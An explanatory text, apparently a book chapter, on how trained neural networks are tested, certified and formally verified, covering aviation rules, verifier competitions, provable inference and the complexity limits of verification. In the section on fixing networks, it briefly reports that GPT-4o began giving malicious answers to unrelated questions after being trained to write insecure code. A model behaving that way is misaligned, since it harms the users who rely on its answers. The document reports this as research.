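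The numbers in a network also have no stated reasons. The postcondition explains why `larger` compares $a$ with $b$, but no requirement explains the earlier spam filter's weight of −0.14.

Test coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, is a common measure of how thorough testing has been. It is weak evidence even for written code. Testing `larger` on 5 and 2 and then on 2 and 5 runs every line, but a function that always returned 5 would pass both tests. Still, a line that no test has run points to a case that nobody has tried. Coverage is almost no evidence that a network works, because the code that runs the network consists mostly of short loops that multiply, add and apply a fixed function. One picture is usually enough to run all of this code, whether or not the network can tell a pedestrian from a lamp post.

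Fixing a network is harder too. If a programmer corrects a function and it still meets its contract, every proof that relied on the contract remains valid. Retraining a network can change answers that were already right. The spam filter's second training step corrected its answer on an ordinary message, but also lowered the spam probability of the first message, which was spam, from 0.67 to 0.54. In a large network the side effects can be much stranger. After GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

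*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) describes the choice between explicit rules and learning as a compromise. Systems with explicit rules are often easier to understand and verify, but learned ones usually cope better with large, complicated tasks. An engineer can combine the two by writing code that monitors the learned part. In one of the book's cases, set in a simulated warehouse, a monitor checked that a robot kept a safe distance from a human worker. Distance is easy to put in a formula, and the simulator supplies everyone's position. On a real street, the monitor would first need a way to find people in the camera's picture, which would require another learned component that is hard to verify.

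### How aviation regulators handle learned components

Aviation has some of the strictest rules for written software. Its main standard, DO-178C, requires developers of the most critical software to link each requirement to more detailed requirements, and to link those to the code and tests. The links run in both directions, so a reviewer can start from a line of code and find the requirement it serves. Developers derive tests from the requirements, then measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. If the tests miss some code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may do something nobody asked for.

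In a trained network, this chain breaks at the weights. According to *Technical Discipline*, a US Federal Aviation Administration page on machine learning, assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal, numbered 2025-07, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

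In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA lists the evidence it wants from developers. They still have to define requirements, test the system, track versions and connect all this to the aircraft's safety assessment. They also have to control how they collect, select and label data. They must declare the conditions in which the system will operate, which EASA calls the operational domain, show that the data represent those conditions, and monitor performance in use.

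A requirement such as "detect the runway in rain" then leads, in effect, to a set of rainy pictures and a test result instead of lines of code. This is a sensible substitute, and declaring the operational domain directly addresses distribution shift. But it gives only statistical evidence about behaviour, so the developers may have good data from every kind of weather and still not know whether the network relies on the runway's edges or on something that usually lies beside them.

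The US approach depends on whether a system keeps learning. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* explains that the FAA separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in operation, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt. A learning system may become less safe after approval, so the FAA suggests it may need continuous monitoring or repeated certification. The US industry group AIA supports this distinction and wants regulators to begin with lower-risk uses.

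*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report of FAA-sponsored research, notes uncertainty about how to certify learned systems with confidence. Slides from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) show that their joint committee had worked on the subject since 2019 and aimed to publish guidelines in June 2026 for developing and assuring such systems.

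*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies a different approach to a system that would help line an aircraft up with the runway. DAL A is the strictest level, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The developer argues for three "overarching properties" instead of following a fixed list of steps. These are that the defined behaviour is what people want, that the system has this behaviour, and that anything else in it does no unacceptable harm. The developer then doesn't need to link each weight to a requirement. But the third property seems especially hard to establish for a network, because nobody can easily separate the parts that serve the defined behaviour from the rest. The report is research and does not represent FAA policy.

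### Proving which model answered

Engineers can prove that a particular network produced a particular answer, even for the largest networks. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs for language models. Users of an online model normally can't tell whether the provider has substituted a cheaper one or an attacker has altered the reply.

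With FlashProve, the provider first publishes a commitment, a file that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. The provider then attaches to each reply a cryptographic proof that the committed weights produced it. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof without having access to the weights or rerunning the model.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 MB and takes around 20 seconds to check. Producing proofs takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

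FlashProve has the usual gap between a proof and a running program. The researchers proved in Lean that their protocol is sound, meaning a provider can't feasibly get a false claim past the verifier. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two gave the same result on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so people still have to compare them.

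This kind of proof is possible because its specification is complete. The weights and the rules for multiplying and adding them determine exactly what the network should compute. The specification doesn't cover whether the answer is true, so a false answer from the committed model also gets a valid proof. An outside evaluator could still use FlashProve to confirm that the model people are using is the one that passed its tests.

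## Machine-checked proofs about trained networks

Nobody can write down exactly which pictures contain a pedestrian, but people can state narrower properties of a network precisely enough to prove them. Most of these properties have the same form. They specify a set of inputs, $D_{\text{in}}$, and a set of acceptable outputs, $D_{\text{out}}$, and require the network $f$ to satisfy

$$x \in D_{\text{in}} \implies f(x) \in D_{\text{out}}$$

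for every $x$. This is a precondition and a postcondition, like those of `larger`. For a network that estimates how long an aircraft part will last, an engineer might require the estimate to stay within a certain range whenever the sensor readings do.

The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness, which requires the network's answer to stay the same for every input within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ of a given input $c$:

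$$\lVert x - c \rVert \le \varepsilon \implies \arg\max f(x) = \arg\max f(c)$$

Here $f$ gives each class a score, and arg max picks the class with the highest score. For pictures, the distance is usually the largest change to any one pixel value, and a common choice of $\varepsilon$ is one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels. Even this small change allows $3^{150{,}528}$ versions of a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, too many to test. A proof can cover them all and rule out adversarial examples that close to the picture. But a robust network can still be wrong, like the pedestrian detector that always answers "no".

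### Bounds and cases

A network with one input and two units is enough to show how such a proof works. The input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and the output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

where ReLU, as before, replaces negative numbers with zero. The property to prove is that $y$ is at most 1.5.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range neither proves nor refutes the property. In fact $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, so it never exceeds 1. The calculated range is too wide because the method bounds each unit separately, as if both could equal 1 at once.

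Splitting the range at $x = 0$ solves the problem. When $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives at most 1. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, the second unit gives 0 and the first gives at most 1. These cases cover every input, and $y$ is at most 1 in both, so the property holds.

Calculating ranges layer by layer is called bound propagation, and combining it with splitting is called branch-and-bound. A program that does this, called a verifier, first calculates bounds for the whole problem. If they are too loose to prove the property, it splits the problem into cases, either by dividing an input's range or by treating a ReLU unit's zero and positive outputs separately. It discards each case it can prove and splits the others again. It also looks for counterexamples. For example, trying $x = 1$ would refute the property "$y$ is at most 0.9", which no amount of splitting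 could prove. A verifier can also run out of time, because $n$ undecided units can produce up to $2^n$ cases.

Tighter bounds leave fewer cases to check, so many verifiers bound each unit with a straight line instead of a fixed number. Take $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ as an example. Between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is never above the line $(x+1)/2$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is never above $(1-x)/2$. Adding the two lines cancels $x$ and gives $y \le 1$ without splitting into cases. For the lower bound, any line $\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 works, because it stays at or below $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. A verifier can adjust these slopes by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as possible.

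Splitting can also reveal where a network departs from a rule that it seems to follow. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network that computes the larger of two numbers exactly:

$$\max(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-b)$$

A second network in these lecture notes has the same structure but untidy weights such as 0.33 and −0.1. It gives 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, so it also seems to return roughly the larger number. Suppose someone wants to prove that it is never off by more than 0.5 when both inputs are between 0 and 10. There are three cases, depending on which units output zero. In each case the error is a linear formula, so its extreme values are at the corners of the region. The claim fails at one of these corners, where the inputs 10 and 0 give 10.85. This error of 0.85 is the largest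 at any corner, so a proof that the network is never off by more than 1 would succeed.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, one of the first verifiers that could, given enough time, either prove a property of a deep network or find a counterexample. It extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to networks with ReLU units.

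The test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, implemented as 45 networks with 300 units each. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice and gives the one with the lowest score. One of the ten properties tested is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that there is no conflict. People can write this as a formula because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds instead of pixels. The property also covers a large set of situations, while local robustness covers only inputs close to a given one.

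The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The same networks are now a benchmark in an annual competition for verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

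### What verifiers can handle

The 2025 competition ranked seven verifiers on 25 benchmarks, 16 of them in the main track. The networks ranged in size from about 100 weights to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors, as the best verifiers increasingly do. It settled 2,575 of the 2,699 main-track problems (95%), with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples.

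| Benchmark | Weights per network | Problems settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The 95% depends heavily on the text classifiers, which account for 40% of the main track. All 124 problems that the winner failed to settle in that track involved image classifiers. The text classifiers are two small networks. Each receives 30 numbers that a much larger language model has calculated from a sentence, and the proofs don't cover the larger model.

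The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which makes them far easier. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but every pixel can change, and attention is harder to bound than ReLU. They have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The designers also removed most of the pictures with easy proofs or easily found counterexamples, so 125 out of 200 isn't an estimate for pictures in general.

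Even successful proofs often cover very small sets of inputs. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. No benchmark included a network close to the size of a current large language model.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check, as Lean checks proofs about written software. For now, one benchmark tests the verifiers with 50 false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find. The winner, whose developers designed this benchmark, found all 50. NeuralSAT, the runner-up, found 30 but classified 12 of the false properties as true. CORA, which came fourth overall, classified 18 as true and found no counterexamples.

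The official scoring didn't penalise those 30 false claims. A counterexample counted only if it violated the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran it, even though the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. When Kaulen and colleagues also scored the results with a tolerance of one millionth, the number of wrong answers in the main track, including missing counterexamples, rose from 62 to 495. The winner had none under either rule. SobolBox gave 437 of the 495. It looks for violations by sampling inputs and can declare a property true without proving it.

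The choice of rule decided who won one benchmark. NNV got the best official score on the CIFAR-100 photographs by reporting 190 of the 200 properties as true. But α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's results were wrong, and under the rule with the tolerance its score fell to zero. These errors may have arisen because NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

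### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounding

Rounding can also invalidate a correct proof. Many verifiers reason about real numbers, but a computer usually stores each number in 32 bits or fewer and rounds after every operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate the difference with SoftSign, a function that some networks use instead of ReLU:

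$$\mathrm{SoftSign}(x) = \frac{x}{1+|x|}$$

With real numbers, SoftSign always rises as $x$ rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to about 0.93749994 at $x = 15.000003$. A proof over the real numbers that SoftSign never falls therefore does not hold for a program that uses 32-bit arithmetic.

Each rounding error is tiny, but a network performs many operations, and even the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. If two classes have almost the same score, a small change can switch which one scores higher. Manino and colleagues cite research in which these differences were large enough to invalidate many proofs from network verifiers. Some verifiers account for rounding, including PyRAT, which came third in the competition.

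Another option is to verify the code that runs the network, including its arithmetic. To test this approach, Manino and colleagues wrote 912 tasks in the programming language C, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 weights. They knew the right answer to each task. For a function of one 32-bit number, for example, they could test all 4.3 billion or so inputs. On average, eight general-purpose software verifiers got 11% of the tasks right and 3% wrong. The verifiers gave no verdict on the rest and couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

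Most of the verifiers had improved considerably after the researchers released an earlier version of the tasks, so part of the problem may be that few people had tried to verify this kind of code. The experiment tested only automatic verifiers, so it doesn't show how well language models would do if they wrote the proofs in a proof assistant, as they did for the software libraries.

Verifiers also need an exact statement of the question. Most use a language called VNN-LIB, but its first version didn't let users specify whether a property concerned real numbers or rounded ones. It also lacked a formal grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, redesigned the language. Apart from a line that gives the version, the earlier question about $y$ would look like this:

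```
(declare-network net
  (declare-input  X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
```

The last three lines describe a counterexample. If no 32-bit numbers satisfy them all, the property holds.

The new version also lets a question refer to several networks or to activations in hidden layers. Previously, people comparing two networks had to merge them into one file, so the file they verified wasn't the one they used. Roy and colleagues checked their definitions in Agda, a proof assistant. However, ONNX, the usual file format for networks, still has no formal definition of what its operations compute. The new standard only lists what such a definition must contain.

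### From a network to a whole device

A property of a network is often useful only as part of a larger argument. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The patient takes a dose every 12 hours, and the network chooses each one from the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units.

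The researchers wanted to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit $L$, however many doses the patient takes. A network verifier can't prove this alone, because it considers one decision at a time and the drug's concentration follows a curve with exponentials. They therefore looked for a simpler property of the network that would be enough. In their model of the body, a dose raises the concentration to a peak, after which it falls. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so for a given patient it is the dose times a constant $k$. If $f(c)$ is the dose that the network chooses at concentration $c$, the property is

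$$c + k f(c) \le L \quad \text{for every } c \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } L$$

For example, if the limit is 20 and the current concentration is 14, the dose may raise it by at most 6 at its peak. Marabou, a network verifier, checks this for every combination of temperature, blood count, age and weight within set ranges.

The rest of the argument is a Rocq proof by induction, one dose at a time. Suppose the concentration is within the limit when the next dose is due. If the gap between doses is long enough, the earlier doses have all passed their peaks, so their combined contribution can only fall. The new dose adds at most $k f(c)$, so the total stays within the limit until the following dose. The Rocq proof works for any patient whose constants meet its conditions, but Marabou has to repeat its check for each patient's value of $k$.

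The Rocq proof needs only one fact about the network, which Marabou verifies, so the proof doesn't require understanding how the network works. But Rocq accepts that fact as an assumption without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole result.

The theorem also has a gap because its total includes only the doses the network chose. Any drug already in the blood at the start affects the first dose but is then left out of the sum. The same argument could probably cover that drug too, since its concentration only falls.

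The model of the body is deliberately simple, and Sirman and colleagues trained the network on simulated patients. They haven't evaluated how well it treats an infection. The safety property doesn't cover this, since a network that gave hardly any vancomycin would also satisfy the property.

### Proofs built on an explanation

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work from a network's weights without using an explanation of how the network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation could shorten a proof. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are $64^4$, or about 17 million, possible sequences, so a computer can test them all. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

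Each network has a single attention layer and no blocks of neurons. At the last position, it divides its attention among the four numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much as it would give a number 1 smaller. With the sequence 5, 39, 40, 12, the network gives about 77% of its attention to 40, about 23% to 39 and almost none to the rest. It then raises each number's score as a possible answer in proportion to that number's share of attention, so 40 gets the highest score.

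The order of the numbers hardly matters, since average accuracy stayed almost the same when the researchers removed the part of the calculation that depends on position. The network can pass information directly from the last number to the answer, but this has little effect. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but these can determine the answer only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences.

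Each proof in this study guarantees a minimum accuracy over all the sequences. It consists of a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of such a network, and a record of that calculation for one network's weights. The record is by far the longer part, so the researchers measured a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the record. They tried 102 proof strategies, and the table shows three of them.

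| Strategy | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | $2^{47}$, about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic: consider numbers three at a time | $2^{25}$, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic: consider numbers at most two at a time | $2^{21}$, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof relies on the fact that attention produces a weighted average, so the effect of a mixture of smaller numbers lies between their separate effects. For the sequence 5, 12, 40, 38, the proof keeps the largest number and the last one, and considers sequences in which the other places contain only 5s and 40s, or only 12s and 40s. If the network is right on all of those, it must be right on the original. This leaves only combinations of three numbers to check, and there are $64^3$ of them, or about 262,000. The proof also assumes the least favourable order each time,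 which weakens the result only slightly because order hardly matters.

The sub-cubic proofs can't check every combination of three numbers, so they calculate the worst case for separate parts of the network and add the results. The sum can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes 0 when some number is small and 10 when it is large, while another part does the opposite. The total is always 10, but adding the two worst cases gives 0.

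Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average effect of one part into the other before looking for the worst case. In the example, the first part then always contributes 10 and the second always 0, so the bound is exact. Without this step, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

The cubic proof is about 4 million times shorter than the complete check, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. The complete check would quickly become impossible for longer sequences, since each extra number multiplies the number of sequences to check by 64, while the length of the cubic proof grows only with the square of the sequence's length.

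The bounds also measure how faithful the explanation is. One simple pattern, in which attention rises with the size of the number, accounts for nearly all of a network's attention scores. Some sub-cubic proofs keep only this pattern and treat the rest as error. Among proofs of the same kind and about the same length, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for networks closer to the simple pattern. The later study of networks that combine permutations, described above, used bounds this way to compare three rival explanations.

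### Why unexplained noise ruins the bounds

The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices. Simplifying the finished table of scores introduces only a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation, and the error in each would also be small, but the proof must then allow for the worst way those errors could combine. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the upper limit they could prove on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guaranteed accuracy became trivial.

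Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small effects, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they largely cancel, and the total is typically about 1 in size. But unless someone can prove that they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total as large as 100. The first example had the same problem, because the calculation allowed both units to equal 1 at once. Here, though, splitting into cases isn't practical, because there are thousands of effects. In a deep network, the overestimate can also grow from layer to layer.

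A proof has to assume the most harmful values for the parts of a network that an explanation leaves out. Ablation experiments replace those parts with zero, an average or a sample, so they rarely reveal when an explanation that does well in experiments would give a useless guarantee. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why the noise in the unexplained parts cancels, in which case a better explanation wouldn't help. They suggest that researchers could argue about what typically happens instead of the worst case, but this would lose the certainty of a proof.

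### Circuits with guarantees

More recent work applies verifiers to part of an explanation. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out some step of its computation. Programs that search for circuits usually start with the whole network, remove one part at a time, and leave it out if the output on sample inputs barely changes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace this test on samples with a proof that covers every input within a small distance of chosen pictures.

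Verifiers normally work on one network, so the researchers join the original network and the circuit into one larger network. Both halves receive the same image, and the verifier must prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. The program removes a part of the circuit only if the verifier, α,β-CROWN, can prove this for the remaining circuit. The table compares 100 circuits from each method on each of four image collections.

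| Images | Sample-based circuits that stayed within the tolerance | Average parts, sample / proof | Average time, sample / proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 s / 50 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 s / 10 min |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 s / 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 3 min |

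All the circuits found by proof stayed within the tolerance, as the method requires. They were only slightly larger than the sample-based circuits, many of which therefore lacked just a few parts that mattered for nearby pictures.

Another difficulty is choosing what to put in place of the parts outside the circuit. Researchers often set their activations to zero or to an average, but either choice can make a circuit look faithful by luck. Hadad and colleagues also tested whether circuits still worked when the missing parts took any values they could have on nearby images. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed this test, depending on the images and the method. A search that required a proof that each circuit would pass found circuits of about the same size, and all of them passed.

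Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that works, but removing parts one at a time may not find it. If one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing either one alone changes the output, but removing both does not. A program that tests only single removals keeps both parts and may wrongly report that the circuit can't be smaller.

Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, and they give conditions under which their guarantees have this property. They can also calculate a minimum size for any working circuit. They find small groups of parts such that every working circuit must contain at least one part from each group. The smallest selection that includes a part from every group sets the minimum. Some of the circuits they found were exactly this size, which proves that no smaller circuit works.

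A certified circuit shows which parts are enough to reproduce the network's output near certain pictures, but not what those parts detect. A different set of pictures may need a different circuit. The method is also limited by the verifiers it uses. Each removal requires a new proof, and searches on the CIFAR-10 network took nearly an hour on average, even though it had fewer than about a hundred parts to consider.

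## Limits: what cannot be proved, computed or tested

Better programs and faster chips will let verifiers handle larger networks, but some limits will remain. Some questions about networks are hard for any algorithm, and some behaviours are hard to find because somebody hid them. Testing can't establish that a failure is extremely rare, and a proof about a mathematical model doesn't establish that the model matches the world. People often confuse these limits, for example when they cite the halting problem as a reason nobody can verify an AI system.

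### A logic puzzle inside a network

A network verifier looks for an input in a given region that makes the network produce a forbidden output. For ReLU networks this problem is NP-complete, which means that its solutions are easy to check, and that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

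The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Bollig's example has four yes-or-no variables and three conditions. We can think of it as a dinner party, where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are 1 if Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan come, respectively, and 0 if they don't. The network has one ReLU unit for each condition, whose formula gives 1 if the guest list meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't.

| Condition | Formula | Ann and Cat come | Bob and Dan come |
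|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bob or Cat comes | $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b-c)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Ann stays away, Bob comes or Cat stays away | $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-1)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Bob stays away, Cat comes or Dan comes | $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(b-c-d)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 2 | 3 |

A total of 3 means that the guest list solves the puzzle. But a network also accepts fractions, and setting all four inputs to 0.5 gives a total of 3 as well. In fact, half a guest each would "solve" every puzzle of this type, including those with no solution. The network therefore needs some extra units, which compute

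$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-x) - 0.5$$

for each input $x$. This is 0 only when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1. Now ask a verifier whether any inputs between 0 and 1 make the total 3 and all four of these checks 0. The answer is yes exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The network is not much bigger than the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would be fast on every such puzzle, and these puzzles are known to be NP-complete.

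Verifying a ReLU network is no harder than solving other NP-complete problems. Once we guess which ReLU units output zero, only linear inequalities remain, and a computer can solve those quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this argument to fill a gap in the original proof by Katz and colleagues, who had guessed the input itself without showing that it needs only a manageable number of digits.

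All this concerns the search for a counterexample. Nobody knows of a kind of evidence that would prove no counterexample exists and always be short and easy to check.

### Undecidable questions and what they assume

An algorithm can always decide whether a ReLU network with a fixed number of layers accepts at least one input, though it may take a long time. But for recurrent networks, which run in a loop, Bollig proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a network accepts at least one string.

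*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies ReLU networks with at most four units in any layer, where each output becomes the next input, much as a network controlling a machine acts repeatedly. Even for networks this narrow, deciding whether they can reach a given region gets harder as the limit on the number of steps grows. If the limit is no larger than the description of the problem, the problem is NP-complete. If the limit can be exponentially larger (a billion takes only ten digits to write), it is NEXP-complete, so provably no fast algorithm solves every case. With no limit, it is undecidable.

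In the proof, the network simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The network has to store the tape in ordinary numbers, so each 0 on the tape becomes the digit 1 in base 4, and each 1 becomes the digit 3. The tape 011, for example, becomes 0.133 in base 4, or 0.484375 in decimal. Plain binary wouldn't work, because 0.0111... and 0.1 are the same number but represent different tapes. Using only the digits 1 and 3 also leaves a gap between numbers with different first digits, which lets a continuous function such as ReLU read the first digit.

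Most points in the region a verifier must consider are not valid tapes. No ReLU network can convert them into valid ones, so Bournez and colleagues reserve one of the four numbers as a warning flag. It becomes positive as soon as the machine reads an invalid digit and never returns to zero.

The undecidability result assumes numbers with unlimited digits as well as unlimited time. An ordinary 64-bit number keeps only about 26 base-4 digits, so a real computer would lose part of any longer tape. A computer with fixed memory also has a finite number of states, so a network running in a loop must eventually repeat itself. The theorem doesn't apply in this case because a program could, in principle, follow every path until it repeats. But there are usually far too many states to do this, so the problem may still be impossible to solve in practice.

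Rice's theorem is a more general result that people often cite against verification. If some programs have a certain property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. But the theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one program, such as the three-line function `larger`. Manino and colleagues point out that software verification is undecidable in general, but all of their test problems had known answers. A particular network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, and on a real computer it has finitely many possible inputs, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent us from proving something about it.

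Nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide general statements about networks that use smooth functions such as tanh. Bollig shows that this question is equivalent to one Alfred Tarski asked about the exponential function. Bournez and colleagues prove that a version of the problem that allows a small margin of error is NP-complete, and therefore decidable, for most common smooth functions.

### How hard it is to find an explanation

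Similar results exist for explanations. Suppose the spam filter with three yes-or-no attributes and the rule "money and a link" has flagged message 111, which mentions money, has a link and comes from an unknown sender. A user might ask what would have to change for the message to get through. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues work out how hard it is to compute answers to three such questions for different kinds of model. These include decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions about the input, and single units like the one in the first section, but with a yes-or-no output. "Fast" in the table means that the time grows reasonably slowly with the size of the model.

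| Question | Answer for the spam filter | Decision diagram | Single unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the verdict? | One attribute, such as the link | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of attributes that settles the verdict? | Money and a link | NP-complete | Fast | Probably harder than NP-complete |
| How many of the messages that mention money are spam? | 2 of 4 | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

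The class #P consists of counting problems, and researchers believe that its hardest members are harder than anything else in the table. Questions about the network are never easier to answer than the same questions about the other two models, and are usually harder, which fits the common opinion that networks are less interpretable. Neither the flow chart nor the single unit is easier overall.

Barceló and colleagues don't insist that computing time is the right measure of interpretability, with good reason. A computer can quickly find the smallest change for a single unit with 10,000 inputs, but no person could keep the unit's weights in mind. Conversely, a question that is hard for a computer in general can be trivial to answer for the spam filter, because it has only eight possible messages.

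Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask the same sort of question about circuits. Finding a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces a network's answer on just one input is already NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Many of the other searches they study are hard too, and settling for an approximately smallest circuit often doesn't help. Keeping the network shallow doesn't help in any simple way either. This is consistent with Barceló and colleagues' proof that shallow networks are easier than deep ones for some explanations, because those explanations concern the attributes of the input and not the parts of the network.

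A less ambitious search is much easier. Suppose a researcher lists a network's 1,000 units in any order and switches them off from the top. The network gives its usual answer with every unit on, and we assume that it doesn't with every unit off. Somewhere on the list, then, switching off one more unit must break the behaviour. The researcher can find such a point in about ten runs by first switching off the top half of the list, then repeatedly halving the stretch that must contain the point. The units still on just before that point form a working circuit, and at least one of them is indispensable to it. Others may be superfluous, so this may not be the smallest circuit, but the researcher now knows one place to intervene to control the behaviour.

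Adolfi and colleagues also distinguish a circuit that matches the network on certain known inputs from one that matches it on every input. The two kinds differ in how hard they are to find, which helps explain why, in some experiments, a circuit matches the network on the sampled inputs but not on others.

### Networks trained to be easy to verify

These results describe the worst case. The dinner-party network is as hard as a logic puzzle because somebody built it from one, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce such a network. Although such problems are NP-complete in general, the winner of the 2025 verification competition solved most of those in the main track. Bournez and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis "does not by itself explain solver behavior on trained networks".

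Developers can also train networks with verification in mind. In one method, the training program bounds the network's worst output over a small region around each example and includes this calculated worst case in the loss, so that gradient descent reduces it along with the ordinary error. According to Kaulen and colleagues, CORA, one of the verifiers in the competition, can train robust networks as well as check them.

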